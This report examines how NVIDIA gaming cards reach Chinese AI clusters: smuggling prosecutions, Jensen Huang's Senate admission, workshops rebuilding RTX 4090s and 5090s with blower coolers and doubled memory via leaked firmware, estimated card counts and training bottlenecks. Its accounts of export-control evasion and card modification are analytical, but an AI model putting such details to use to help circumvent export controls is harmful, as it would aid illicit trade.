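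Other details suggest the case is mostly about data-centre hardware. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024, before the RTX 5090 was on sale, so prosecutors may have mentioned that card only as an example of a controlled product. In the one transaction Kovar describes, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. Eight H100s alone would have cost about $240,000, so the price fits a server full of data-centre accelerators much better than one with gaming cards.

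Kovar also reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Lui has not been convicted. It would be a mistake to count the full $300 million as trade in RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s.

### Cases about data-centre hardware

Most of the big prosecutions concern AI servers or data-centre chips. The largest began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an employee and a contractor over servers that Kovar values at $2.5 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes high-performance servers assembled in the United States and does not mention gaming cards. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*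 (2026).

A second case also concerns servers. Prosecutors say two Americans and a Hong Kong national planned to send them to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* connects the case to Super Micro's products.

Operation Gatekeeper, an earlier investigation, also involved advanced AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the government seized over $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, and authorities took two other businessmen into custody.

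These cases show that large-scale smuggling happens, but they provide little evidence of how gaming cards reach Chinese buyers. Prosecutors have good reason to pursue servers first, since a single server can be worth more than a hundred RTX 4090s.

### Why shop sales are hard to trace

Server sales also leave better records than sales of consumer cards. A company that buys hundreds of H100s deals with a manufacturer, which asks who will use them and where. In the ALX Solutions case, investigators could compare the declared users with export records, payments and messages on the defendants' phones. Someone who buys an RTX 4090 in a shop, or from a gamer who is upgrading, usually declares nothing about who will use it.

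Buyers can also get the cards inside ordinary gaming PCs, a purchase that looks to the shop like any other. HotHardware's *Black Market GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs Plucked From Prebuilts Are Going Gangbusters* describes a person in Taiwan who supposedly bought 20 complete computers for their RTX 4090s, to supply AI buyers in China. HotHardware does not confirm the story, but it makes economic sense, because when a card is scarce enough, it can be worth paying for the rest of the computer.

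Burke told ChinaTalk that factories in China assemble many of the RTX 5090s, even though US rules restrict their sale there. This makes the cards even harder to trace, because one that leaves a factory unofficially, perhaps after failing a test, may never pass through an American port or warehouse. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, compared the trade with drug smuggling, but noted that police in the destination country normally try to stop drugs. Few other governments have had much interest in where a graphics card goes once it has left the United States.

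### Huang's Senate testimony

For years NVIDIA played down the smuggling of its chips. According to Burke, Huang called the idea a non-starter and said nobody could fit one of the company's large AI systems in a pocket. Burke replied that such a system does fit in a crate. At a testing firm in Taiwan, where he could not film, staff told him the Grace Blackwell servers in front of him were going to China.

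Huang changed his position at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken NVIDIA's advanced AI chips to China. Huang maintained that the company had followed the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

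Huang's admission concerned computers, and the senators were mainly interested in data-centre hardware. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opens with advanced AI chips reaching Chinese-owned companies through other countries, and with Chinese developers using such chips remotely. Huang's statement therefore settles whether smuggling happens, but it does not show how large the trade in RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s is.

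## What do Chinese workshops change on a gaming card, and why?

Chinese workshops make two main changes to gaming cards. They move the chips to a slimmer board with a different cooler, so that several cards fit side by side in a server. On some cards they also double the memory. Neither change makes the GPU itself faster.

### The first reports

In November 2023 a user of the Chinese web forum Tieba posted photographs of a factory that was taking RTX 4090s apart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers removed the GPU and memory chips from each card and put them on a new circuit board. They then added a blower cooler, whose single fan pushes hot air out of one end of the card. The bare boards and old coolers went to the second-hand market, sometimes for less than $50.

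The photographs showed pallets of cards from several brands, including Gainward, Palit and Asus. The factory had reportedly received them before the US restrictions took effect, so in this case the conversion made cards already in China more useful and did not get around the export rules, despite the article's title.

TechPowerUp and Data Center Dynamics reported the same story, but both relied on the Tieba posts, so they add little independent support. Photographs of a finished card appeared a few days later. Mujtaba's *Repurposed NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 AI GPUs For Chinese Market Pictured* described a two-slot card with a large vent at the back, and boxes of similar cards ready for shipping. Mujtaba assumed that an AI company had ordered them, but the pictures do not show who the buyer was.

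### Fitting the card into a server

The first problem is size. A gaming RTX 4090 usually has a thick heatsink and three fans, and the largest models fill four expansion slots, while a blower card fills two. A builder can therefore fit four blower cards in the space of two of the largest gaming cards.

The second problem is heat. The fans on a gaming card blow air through the heatsink and into the computer's case. That works well for one card, but when several sit side by side, each draws in air that its neighbours have already warmed. A blower sends the hot air out of the back of the case. This also suits servers, where air normally flows from front to back. In *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators*, Harper gives both size and airflow as reasons for the conversions.

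Workshops need a new board partly because of where the power plug sits. Gaming cards usually have it on the long top edge, where the cable sticks up towards the lid of a server. Workshops move it to the end of the board, which makes the cables easier to route, according to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*. A standard board presumably also saves work, because each brand of gaming card has its own layout and would otherwise need its own cooler.

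TechRadar adds that the GPU works the same after the move. A converted RTX 4090 is no faster than before and, unless the workshop also adds memory, still has 24 GB, although many headlines call it an "AI accelerator".

A few manufacturers, including MSI and Manli, made RTX 4090 blower cards. Tom's Hardware reported that these were hard to find in China even before the restrictions and almost impossible to find afterwards, which left unmet demand that the workshops could supply.

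### Doubling the memory

An RTX 4090 has twelve memory chips of 2 GB each, all on one side of the board. The card uses GDDR6X memory, and in 2024 no larger GDDR6X chips were available, as Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* pointed out. Workshops therefore fit twice as many chips, twelve on each side of a new board. NVIDIA uses the same layout, called clamshell, on some of its professional cards.

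The RTX 3090 also has 24 memory positions, each holding a 1 GB chip. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that the board of a rebuilt RTX 4090 closely resembles boards from the RTX 3090's generation.

Doubling the number of memory chips doubles the card's capacity but leaves its bandwidth at about 1,000 GB per second. The GPU still has a 384-bit connection to its memory, or 32 bits for each of twelve channels, and in the clamshell layout two chips share each channel.

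A Russian technician, VIK-on, has demonstrated the conversion. *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that VIK-on moved the GPU and twelve memory chips from an MSI gaming card to a new board, then added twelve more chips from defective cards. The board and blower cooler came from a Chinese kit, and the board already had most of its small components in place. PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is slightly easier* covers the same demonstration.

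The card also needs modified firmware, the built-in software that tells the computer what hardware the card has. With this firmware, the rebuilt RTX 4090 runs on NVIDIA's ordinary drivers. VIK-on used a leaked version. Repairers had earlier learned to switch off faulty memory channels on NVIDIA cards, which produced unusual cards such as an RTX 3090 with 20 GB. Modders then used similar methods to add memory. The teardown attributes this to internal NVIDIA tools that hackers obtained, and TechSpot links similar work on the RTX 5080 to a 2022 breach at the company.

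There is little doubt that working 48 GB cards exist, though the early evidence was limited. In August 2024 it consisted of screenshots from a customer of AutoDL, a Chinese cloud company, whose log files listed an RTX 4090D with 48,639 MB of memory. The customer posted no pictures of the card and no speed tests. Since then, VIK-on has built a 48 GB RTX 4090, and the Russian YouTube channel My Computer has separately taken apart and tested a finished one from a shop.

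### What 48 GB makes possible

The extra memory is especially useful for inference. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* lists a 70-billion-parameter model at 38.9 GB when stored at about four bits per parameter. That is far too big for an ordinary RTX 4090 but fits on one 48 GB card. The memory bandwidth is unchanged, so having to read 38.9 GB for every token limits a single user to 26 tokens per second.

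Training still usually takes several cards. A seven-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB of memory to train, which takes at least three 48 GB cards, compared with five 24 GB ones. Using fewer cards also reduces the amount of data sent between them.

Fine-tuning with LoRA can benefit more. At 16 bits per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB, which is slightly too much for an ordinary RTX 4090 but leaves 22 GB free on a rebuilt one.

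A workshop can double an RTX 4090D's memory without pushing the card over any US export threshold, because none of those thresholds is based on memory capacity.

### Larger versions that remain unconfirmed

Sellers and social media users have also described cards with 96 GB or 128 GB of memory. The RTX 5090 normally has 16 chips of 2 GB each, so a two-sided board would have room for 32, or 64 GB in total. With 32 chips, reaching 96 GB would require 3 GB chips, and reaching 128 GB would require 4 GB chips.

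| Card | Normal memory | Rebuilt or rumoured memory | Chips required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 or 4090D | 24 GB | 48 GB | 24 × 2 GB | Hands-on demonstration and teardown |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 96 GB | 24 × 4 GB | Social media accounts of factory claims |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB | 32 × 3 GB | Online sales listing |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB | 32 × 4 GB | Screenshot and asking price |

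The 96 GB RTX 4090 rumour began in March 2025 with an X user, eisneim, who had gone to a Shenzhen factory to exchange a 24 GB card for a 48 GB one. According to TechSpot (2025), an employee there said the 96 GB version was still in testing, and eisneim expected it within three or four months. ITC.ua (2025) cited another X user, who had heard from one factory that a 96 GB card was impossible and from another that it was easy. The first answer is more convincing, because the card would need GDDR6X chips with twice the capacity of any that Notebookcheck could find in 2024.

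The 128 GB RTX 5090 has a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* noted that no manufacturer had announced the 4 GB chips the card would probably need, but still treated a screenshot from NVIDIA's monitoring software as proof that the card worked. The screenshot is weak evidence because modified firmware can change the amount of memory a card reports.

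A 96 GB RTX 5090 is more plausible. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design and has 96 GB on a two-sided board, and suitable 3 GB memory chips exist. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* found a Shenzhen company offering one for $3,888, 35% less than an unmodified RTX 5090 cost in the United States. That price is hard to believe, since the workshop would have to obtain an RTX 5090 and buy 32 of the 3 GB chips. Gerke's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* also questioned the price and specifications.

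Workshops have doubled the memory of cheaper cards too. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* describes cards upgraded from 16 GB to 32 GB and listed on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. TweakTown attributes the extra memory to larger chips, but the RTX 4080 already uses 2 GB chips, so a board with chips on both sides is more likely.

### From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090

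Workshops began converting RTX 3090s soon after the first reports about the RTX 4090. Harper sensibly points out that some AI models need memory more than speed, and the older card has as much memory as the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware has since mentioned a 48 GB RTX 3090. That upgrade may be simpler, because the original board already has 24 memory positions and a workshop could presumably replace each 1 GB chip with a 2 GB one.

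Blower versions of the RTX 5090D appeared in 2025. *Chinese Firms Equip GeForce RTX 5090D with Blower-Type Coolers for AI Workstations* linked them to the earlier conversions. A video in Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 5090D leaked on Bilibili* showed a two-slot card with the usual 32 GB and the power plug at the rear. Later photographs showed unbranded cards with labels suggesting they were full RTX 5090s. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPUs with blower-style coolers appear in China*, none of NVIDIA's partners had announced such a model.

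The most detailed look at the process is a 2025 video by Ajian Talk, a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili, filmed at CT, a company in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes stacks of retail RTX 5090s from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D. Workers test each card and reject faulty ones. Machines then melt the solder under the GPU and memory chips, lift the chips off and clean them. The chips get new solder balls, which form their electrical contacts, before going onto a new board. After assembly, CT runs each card for 24 hours and repeatedly switches it on and off. Up to eight finished cards fit in one server.

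The video is good evidence that at least one company was converting full RTX 5090s with industrial equipment. It does not show how many the company converted, how it obtained them or who bought them. Khan guessed from the same footage, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, that the lab had "probably transformed thousands". The host also said that CT used only the best GPUs and better components than gaming cards have. Those claims would help sell the cards, and a viewer cannot check them from a video.

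HKEPC, a Hong Kong technology outlet, shared more footage in October 2026. It shows workers removing three-fan coolers and separating the chips from their boards, and HKEPC says they test the finished cards with graphics programs before packing them. Kicevski (2026), in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks*, cautions that the footage does not establish how many cards the workshop handles or how much it adds to shortages. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) attributes an estimate of thousands of conversions a day to Tom's Hardware, but that estimate also rests on leaked footage.

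### Heat, noise and reliability

Blower cards are loud because one small fan has to do the cooling of three, though the noise matters less in a server room than in an office. The 48 GB RTX 4090 that My Computer tested reached 65 decibels, with its fan spinning at over 5,000 revolutions per minute.

The cooling worked well in that test. After half an hour of demanding graphics, the GPU was at 70°C and the memory at 86°C, and the card kept a steady clock speed of about 2.7 GHz. But the test was much shorter than a training run, which can last for weeks, often with hot cards on both sides. The RTX 5090, at up to 575 watts, is harder to cool. 3DTested doubted that a blower could handle that much heat without slowing the card down or making excessive noise. CT reportedly says its version is stable at 600 watts.

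Rebuilt cards have no NVIDIA warranty, and buyers may not know who did the soldering. A poor solder joint can work at first but fail after repeated heating and cooling. TweakTown calls stability under sustained AI work "anyone's guess" until the cards have been in use for longer.

Modified firmware adds another risk. The cards work with NVIDIA's current drivers, but NVIDIA has no obligation to keep them working. If a future driver rejected the altered memory size, owners would have to keep using an older driver or find new unofficial firmware.

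The chips may also be older than the card looks. Hardware Corner reports that the memory on the My Computer card appeared new but that the GPU may have come from a used card. Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers* reports that companies take apart 48 GB cards from data centres, refurbish them and resell them as new. Gamers Nexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage chips from dead boards. A salvaged GPU may be sound if only its old board was faulty, but the buyer can't easily find out how heavily it was used.

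Scammers put some of the leftover boards up for sale as complete RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, according to Tom's Hardware. The fake RTX 4090 with the plastic chip, marked with a 2030 production date, may have started out as one of these boards.

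## Who runs the clusters, and how many cards are involved?

Nobody appears to have published a count of all the gaming cards in China's AI clusters. The known users range from research institutes with a single server to an AI company with several hundred. The best-known figure for the trade in rebuilt cards comes from a factory manager, who told the Financial Times that workers had taken apart more than 4,000 NVIDIA gaming cards in December 2023.

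### One factory's count

Two factory managers and two chip buyers told the Financial Times that factories and workshops were stripping thousands of gaming cards a month for conversion, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) dates the newspaper's report to 10 January 2024.

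Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one factory repurposed around 1,000 NVIDIA gaming cards in November 2023 and about 4,000 in December. The RTX 4090 was the most popular card for rebuilding, but the counts are not limited to that model.

The managers said the main customers were public enterprises, and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled enough data-centre accelerators before the United States tightened its rules in October. Companies with more money or foresight had been able to buy A800s and H800s legally for about a year before then. The managers did not mention China's largest technology firms as customers.

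December may have been unusual, because the factory could have been working through a single large delivery from the rush before the November deadline. The factory was also testing batches of the RTX 4090D, which suggests its managers expected the original card to run short. The RTX 4090D keeps all the RTX 4090's memory and about 89% of its peak speed, so the Financial Times's suggestion that it might be too weak for training large language models seems overstated.

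Several outlets, including Data Center Dynamics, repeated the figure of 4,000, but they all took it from the same interview. No outsider checked it against the factory's records. The Tieba photographs show pallets of cards, which makes a count in the thousands believable but doesn't confirm it.

### What 4,000 cards amount to

If all 4,000 cards were RTX 4090s, their combined peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic can be converted into H100s as follows:

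4,000 × 165 ÷ 989 ≈ 670 H100-equivalents

On the same basis, November's 1,000 cards equal about 170 H100s. The true figures are probably lower, because some of the cards were slower. If all 4,000 had been RTX 3090s, they would have equalled about 290 H100s.

A developer with 4,000 RTX 4090s running nonstop at full speed could repeat the pre-training of Google's PaLM in about 44 days. But real clusters run well below their peak speed, and there is no evidence that the factory's customers put the cards in one place. A laboratory that bought 80 of the cards would have had the equivalent of 13 H100s.

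The largest training clusters in 2026 are far bigger. John Rizzo, an NVIDIA spokesman, said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Rizzo was playing down the Chinese military's purchases, which gave him a reason to cite a high number. But a headline linked from an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器 部分零售报价突破5000美元* (2026), also gives a figure of 100,000 top NVIDIA cards for training OpenAI's GPT-6.

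The cards the factory converted in December have about 0.7% of the combined peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and a smaller share if the cluster has newer, faster chips. Matching those H100s at peak speed would take about 600,000 RTX 4090s, which the factory would need more than twelve years to convert at its December rate. Even if it had kept up that rate throughout 2024, it would have converted 48,000 cards, equivalent to about 8,000 H100s.

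Claims about the RTX 5090 are much larger. Fox and Lion's figure of thousands of conversions a day would mean at least 730,000 cards a year, if "thousands" means at least 2,000. Those cards would equal about 155,000 H100s and cost nearly $1.5 billion at NVIDIA's US launch price. A trade of that size should have left evidence in company accounts or among the companies using the cards.

### Workshops and server builders

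Many of the businesses converting cards seem to be small. Guru3D's *China Repurposing Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs for AI Applications* describes specialised firms buying RTX 4090s in bulk and smaller Chinese manufacturers rebuilding them for "AI farms" and workstations. *RTX 3090s also converted to AI cards!* reports similar work on RTX 3090s and RTX 3090 Tis, and adds that cards that already have blower coolers are used unchanged. Neither article gives the number of cards involved.

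Other companies supply complete clusters. *千卡集群如何做到3周交付* (2026), or "How a thousand-card cluster can be delivered in three weeks", is a promotional article for one of them, Tuneng Technology, published in June on the Chinese portal China.com. It describes an order for several hundred RTX 4090 servers from a leading Chinese company in AI-generated content. Tuneng says it gathered stock from Shenzhen and Shanghai and had the system running less than a month after the contract.

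This is the largest single deployment of RTX 4090s in China that anyone has described in detail. If each server held eight cards, as is common, the 300 servers would hold 2,400 cards, equal to about 400 H100s. However, the article is an advertisement and does not name the customer. The customer wanted the servers for inference, so the order is not evidence of a training cluster of that size.

Server builders also use unmodified gaming cards. In September 2026, 3DM, drawing on TechPowerUp, described photographs of several pallets of new RTX 5090s that workers were unpacking for AI servers. 3DM does not say where the photographs were taken, so they cannot be counted as evidence about China.

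### Rental platforms and their customers

Customers can rent an RTX 4090 by the hour instead of finding and housing one. A small customer may need only one card. For example, a language-model course posted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, requires one 24 GB RTX 4090 per student. It links to a ready-made software environment on AutoDL, the cloud company whose customer posted early evidence of a 48 GB RTX 4090D. The exercises use Alibaba's Qwen models with up to four billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest takes up about 8 GB, so it fits easily on the card.

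PPIO, another Chinese cloud company, has published a January 2026 log of an RTX 4090 running DeepSeek-OCR-2, a model that reads text in images. The log is direct evidence that PPIO has used the card for inference, but only one card appears in it.

Neither company seems to have published how many RTX 3090s or RTX 4090s it has. Rental businesses tend to advertise how many servers, sites or registered developers they have, and these figures cannot be converted into a count of cards of a particular model. Some companies also use graphics cards to stream video games, so even a complete inventory would not show how many were running AI.

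Owners of rental businesses come from varied backgrounds. Huxiu's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026) profiles a Sichuan company that began by giving universities technical support and started renting out computing power in February 2023. Its customers include researchers in chemistry, materials science and biomedicine. Another owner rented out luxury homes before moving into computing power after brokering a server sale in March 2026. Their Melbourne-based company has invested $11 million in Kuala Lumpur, so some Chinese operators' hardware is outside China.

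The article covers computing rental in general, including data-centre accelerators. It cites the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, which put the Chinese rental market at an estimated 68 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. The article does not give gaming cards' share of that market, but Huxiu reports that demand for gaming cards is rising because inference is growing faster than training.

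Some owners are more like small landlords than cloud companies. TMTPost's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了*, published in December 2026, uses the word "landlords" for people in the rental trade who were caught out when the price of a card fell by 4,000 yuan in two weeks. If ownership is spread among many such people, counting only the large platforms would miss some of the cards.

### Former mining cards and idle data centres

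Cryptocurrency mining has supplied cards for AI, but there is little evidence that whole mining sites have become AI clusters. Thubron, in *Nvidia RTX 3080 ex-cryptomining cards are being turned into 20GB AI accelerators*, describes listings for rebuilt RTX 3080s on Xianyu, also known as Goofish. Thubron writes that the cards "likely" came from miners, and the report came from a social media user who posts hardware leaks. Mining halls already have plenty of power and cooling, so an owner could plausibly convert one, but without a named site this remains a guess.

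The evidence for AI data centres is somewhat better. In April 2025, Liang and Chen reported in the Taiwanese trade publication DigiTimes that some Chinese centres were reselling graphics cards (*China's AI data centers resort to reselling graphics cards*). The centres held large stocks of 48 GB RTX 4090Ds, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the article (*Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*).

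DigiTimes gave no number of cards, and Tom's Hardware was unsure whether the centres had ever used them. Demand for some data centres' capacity was still low in October 2026, when Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026) put average use of China's AI computing centres at about 30%. A data centre can therefore hold many more cards than it uses. Resold cards may also be counted twice, first in a data centre's stock and later in a workshop's output.

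### Universities and research institutes

Universities are the best-documented users, though their known card counts are small. Luo and colleagues used 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua, an exceptionally large number, and described them in exceptional detail.

A more typical example comes from *冷冻电镜数据处理系统*, a specification by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Biophysics for one server with eight RTX 4090s. The institute wanted the server to process data from cryo-electron microscopes, which take images of frozen molecules, but also asked for software for developing AI algorithms. The server's peak speed equals that of 1.3 H100s.

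Shanghai Maritime University sought ten RTX 4090s and two A800s for the remote control of a container terminal. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, lists the tender but notes that the university had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS also points out that the university previously supplied a ship-design institute belonging to a state-owned defence manufacturer. That connection is a reason to look closely at the buyer, but the order's stated purpose was civilian.

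C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The average price was about $30,000, roughly what an H100 cost in 2024, so few of the chips can have been gaming cards.

C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. It was also looking for restricted chips, so a university could have bought hundreds of RTX 3090s or RTX 4090Ds without adding to the count.

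### Military purchases

Studies of Chinese military procurement provide many figures for data-centre chips but almost none for gaming cards. The largest study is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records. The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name specific accelerator models. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

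Those four models account for at most 322 records, so at least 218 name only other hardware. Some may concern gaming cards, but they could equally concern older NVIDIA accelerators or Chinese chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* also emphasises the A100 and A800, which made up nearly half of the requests for specific models.

Defence universities were among the buyers. WireScreen found that the National University of Defense Technology had awarded a 396 million yuan contract for a cluster of 474 computers, or about 835,000 yuan per computer. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost 232,000 yuan even at the inflated price of October 2023, so the computers probably contained more expensive hardware.

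Two notices come closer to involving consumer cards. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes one dated 22 January 2025 from the Logistics Support Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Burgiss's heading mentions "4090 Services", possibly a slip for "servers", but the description underneath covers only a server with eight H100s. It is therefore unclear whether the department wanted to buy or rent RTX 4090s, or how many.

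The other notice requested four RTX 6000 cards for a system to support military decisions, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which cites Business Insider. The RTX 6000 is a workstation card, and NVIDIA has used the name for more than one generation.

A request does not prove that the military received the chips. The New York Times notes that WireScreen's records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but not the final deliveries. For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by CSET, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of military procurement documents and found requests for both restricted and unrestricted chips. They said the documents could not show the scale of the military's use of American chips, and all their examples involved data-centre models.

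Renting makes military use even harder to measure. WireScreen found a contract worth 20 million yuan under which the military's Joint Logistics Support Force could buy GPU time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. A contract for hours of computing does not have to specify who owns the cards or how many there are. If a military unit rented RTX 4090s this way, they would not appear in a search for hardware purchases.

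### The published figures

The H100-equivalents below use peak dense 16-bit speeds. A dash means the source gives too little information for a conversion or the figure does not count gaming cards.

| Figure | H100-equivalents | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 gaming cards rebuilt at one factory, November 2023 | Up to 170 | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | Limited: one factory's unchecked count |
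| Over 4,000 at the same factory, December 2023 | Up to about 670 | Financial Times, via Data Center Dynamics and TrendForce | Limited: one manager's account, possibly of an unusual month |
| "Thousands" of gaming cards rebuilt each month across China, January 2024 | – | Financial Times, via China Economic Review | Fair: four people in the trade, but no exact total |
| Several hundred RTX 4090 servers for one AI company, reported June 2026 | About 400 for 300 eight-card servers | *千卡集群如何做到3周交付* | Weak: advertisement with an unnamed customer |
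| Large stocks of 48 GB RTX 4090Ds in data centres, April 2025 | – | Liang and Chen, via Tom's Hardware | Limited: trade press report without a number |
| Thousands of RTX 5090s converted at one workshop, 2025 | – | Khan | Weak: guess from a video |
| Thousands of RTX 5090s converted each day, 2026 | – | Fox and Lion | Very weak: estimate from leaked footage |
| Up to 96 RTX 5090s at Tsinghua, 2026 | 20 | Luo and colleagues | Strong: the researchers' own account |
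| Eight RTX 4090s for a biophysics institute, undated | 1.3 | Institute of Biophysics, CAS | Strong for the specification, not for delivery |
| Ten RTX 4090s sought by Shanghai Maritime University, 2025–26 | 1.7 | C4ADS | Good for the request; contract not yet awarded |
| At least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and institutes, July 2025 to January 2026 | – | C4ADS | Good as a minimum, but probably few gaming cards |
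| Over 540 procurement records naming accelerators, 2019–2025 | – | WireScreen | Good for requests; no separate count of gaming cards |
| "4090 Services" for the Central Military Commission, January 2025 | – | Burgiss | Weak: mentioned only in a heading |
| Four RTX 6000 workstation cards sought by the military | – | Business Insider, via Neowin | Fair for the request; generation unclear |

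## What slows a cluster of gaming cards down?

No training run reaches the peak speeds used to calculate H100-equivalents, but gaming cards usually fall much further short than data-centre accelerators, mainly because they have little memory and slow links.

The calculations below estimate how much each limit slows the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on one server with eight RTX 4090s. They use the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and assume that a card runs at half its peak speed when none of these limits slows it down.

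### Memory

Ordinary training needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for a 16-bit working copy, two for a 16-bit gradient and 12 for optimiser records. Those records are a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its past gradients. Eight RTX 4090s have 192 GB in total, enough for the example model's 112 GB, but each card has only 24 GB, so the 112 GB has to be split across them.

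ZeRO, a method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed training software, splits this data across the cards in stages:

| What the eight cards split | Memory per card | Fits in 24 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB | No |
| Optimiser records (ZeRO-1) | 38.5 GB | No |
| Optimiser records and gradients (ZeRO-2) | 26.3 GB | No |
| Optimiser records, gradients and parameters (ZeRO-3) | 14 GB | Yes |

ZeRO-3 leaves 10 GB per card for activations, the intermediate results that the card needs again when it works backward through the model. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from a different Tsinghua team than *Puro-2B*, puts the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model at 68 GB for one sequence of 16,000 tokens. Activations grow in proportion to text length, so 2,000 tokens would take about 8.5 GB and nearly fill that space.

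The cards can save most of that space by storing only the input to each layer and recalculating the rest when needed. For 2,000 tokens, the stored inputs take up about half a gigabyte. The recalculation requires an extra forward pass through the model, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

The other option is offloading, which means moving part of the data to the server's main memory. If the optimiser records go there, each card needs about 16 GB under ZeRO-2, not counting activations. But the server's CPU usually has to update the parameters, and it is much slower than a GPU. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite 9.6 seconds per update for a model with 32 billion parameters. In proportion, a model with seven billion would take about two seconds.

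A rebuilt RTX 4090 with 48 GB would have room for ZeRO-2 without offloading. ZeRO-2 also greatly reduces communication, because each card keeps all the parameters and does not have to fetch them from other cards.

### The time it takes to exchange gradients

When the cards work on different text, they calculate different gradients. All eight must add their gradients together before updating the model, or their copies of it would diverge. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 14 GB.

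In the usual method, the cards pass pieces of the total around a ring. With *n* cards, each one sends and receives:

2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × 14 GB = 24.5 GB for eight cards

PCIe 4 carries 64 GB per second in total, or 32 GB per second each way, so the exchange takes at least 0.77 seconds. The table compares this with the time each card spends calculating on 2,048 tokens, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

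| Server with eight | Link speed each way | Exchanging gradients | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090s | 32 GB/s | 0.77 s | 1.04 s |
| A800s | 200 GB/s | 0.12 s | 0.55 s |
| H100s | 450 GB/s | 0.05 s | 0.17 s |

These are minimum exchange times. Zhang and colleagues measured an exchange time of 0.24 seconds, twice the minimum, on an A800 server. The exchange still took up 45% of each step because they gave the cards so little text.

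Processing more text per step reduces the share of time spent exchanging gradients, because the amount of gradient data stays the same. With 65,000 tokens per card, the RTX 4090s would calculate for 33 seconds and need only 0.77 seconds for the exchange. Software can also start sending the gradients of some layers while the cards are still working on others.

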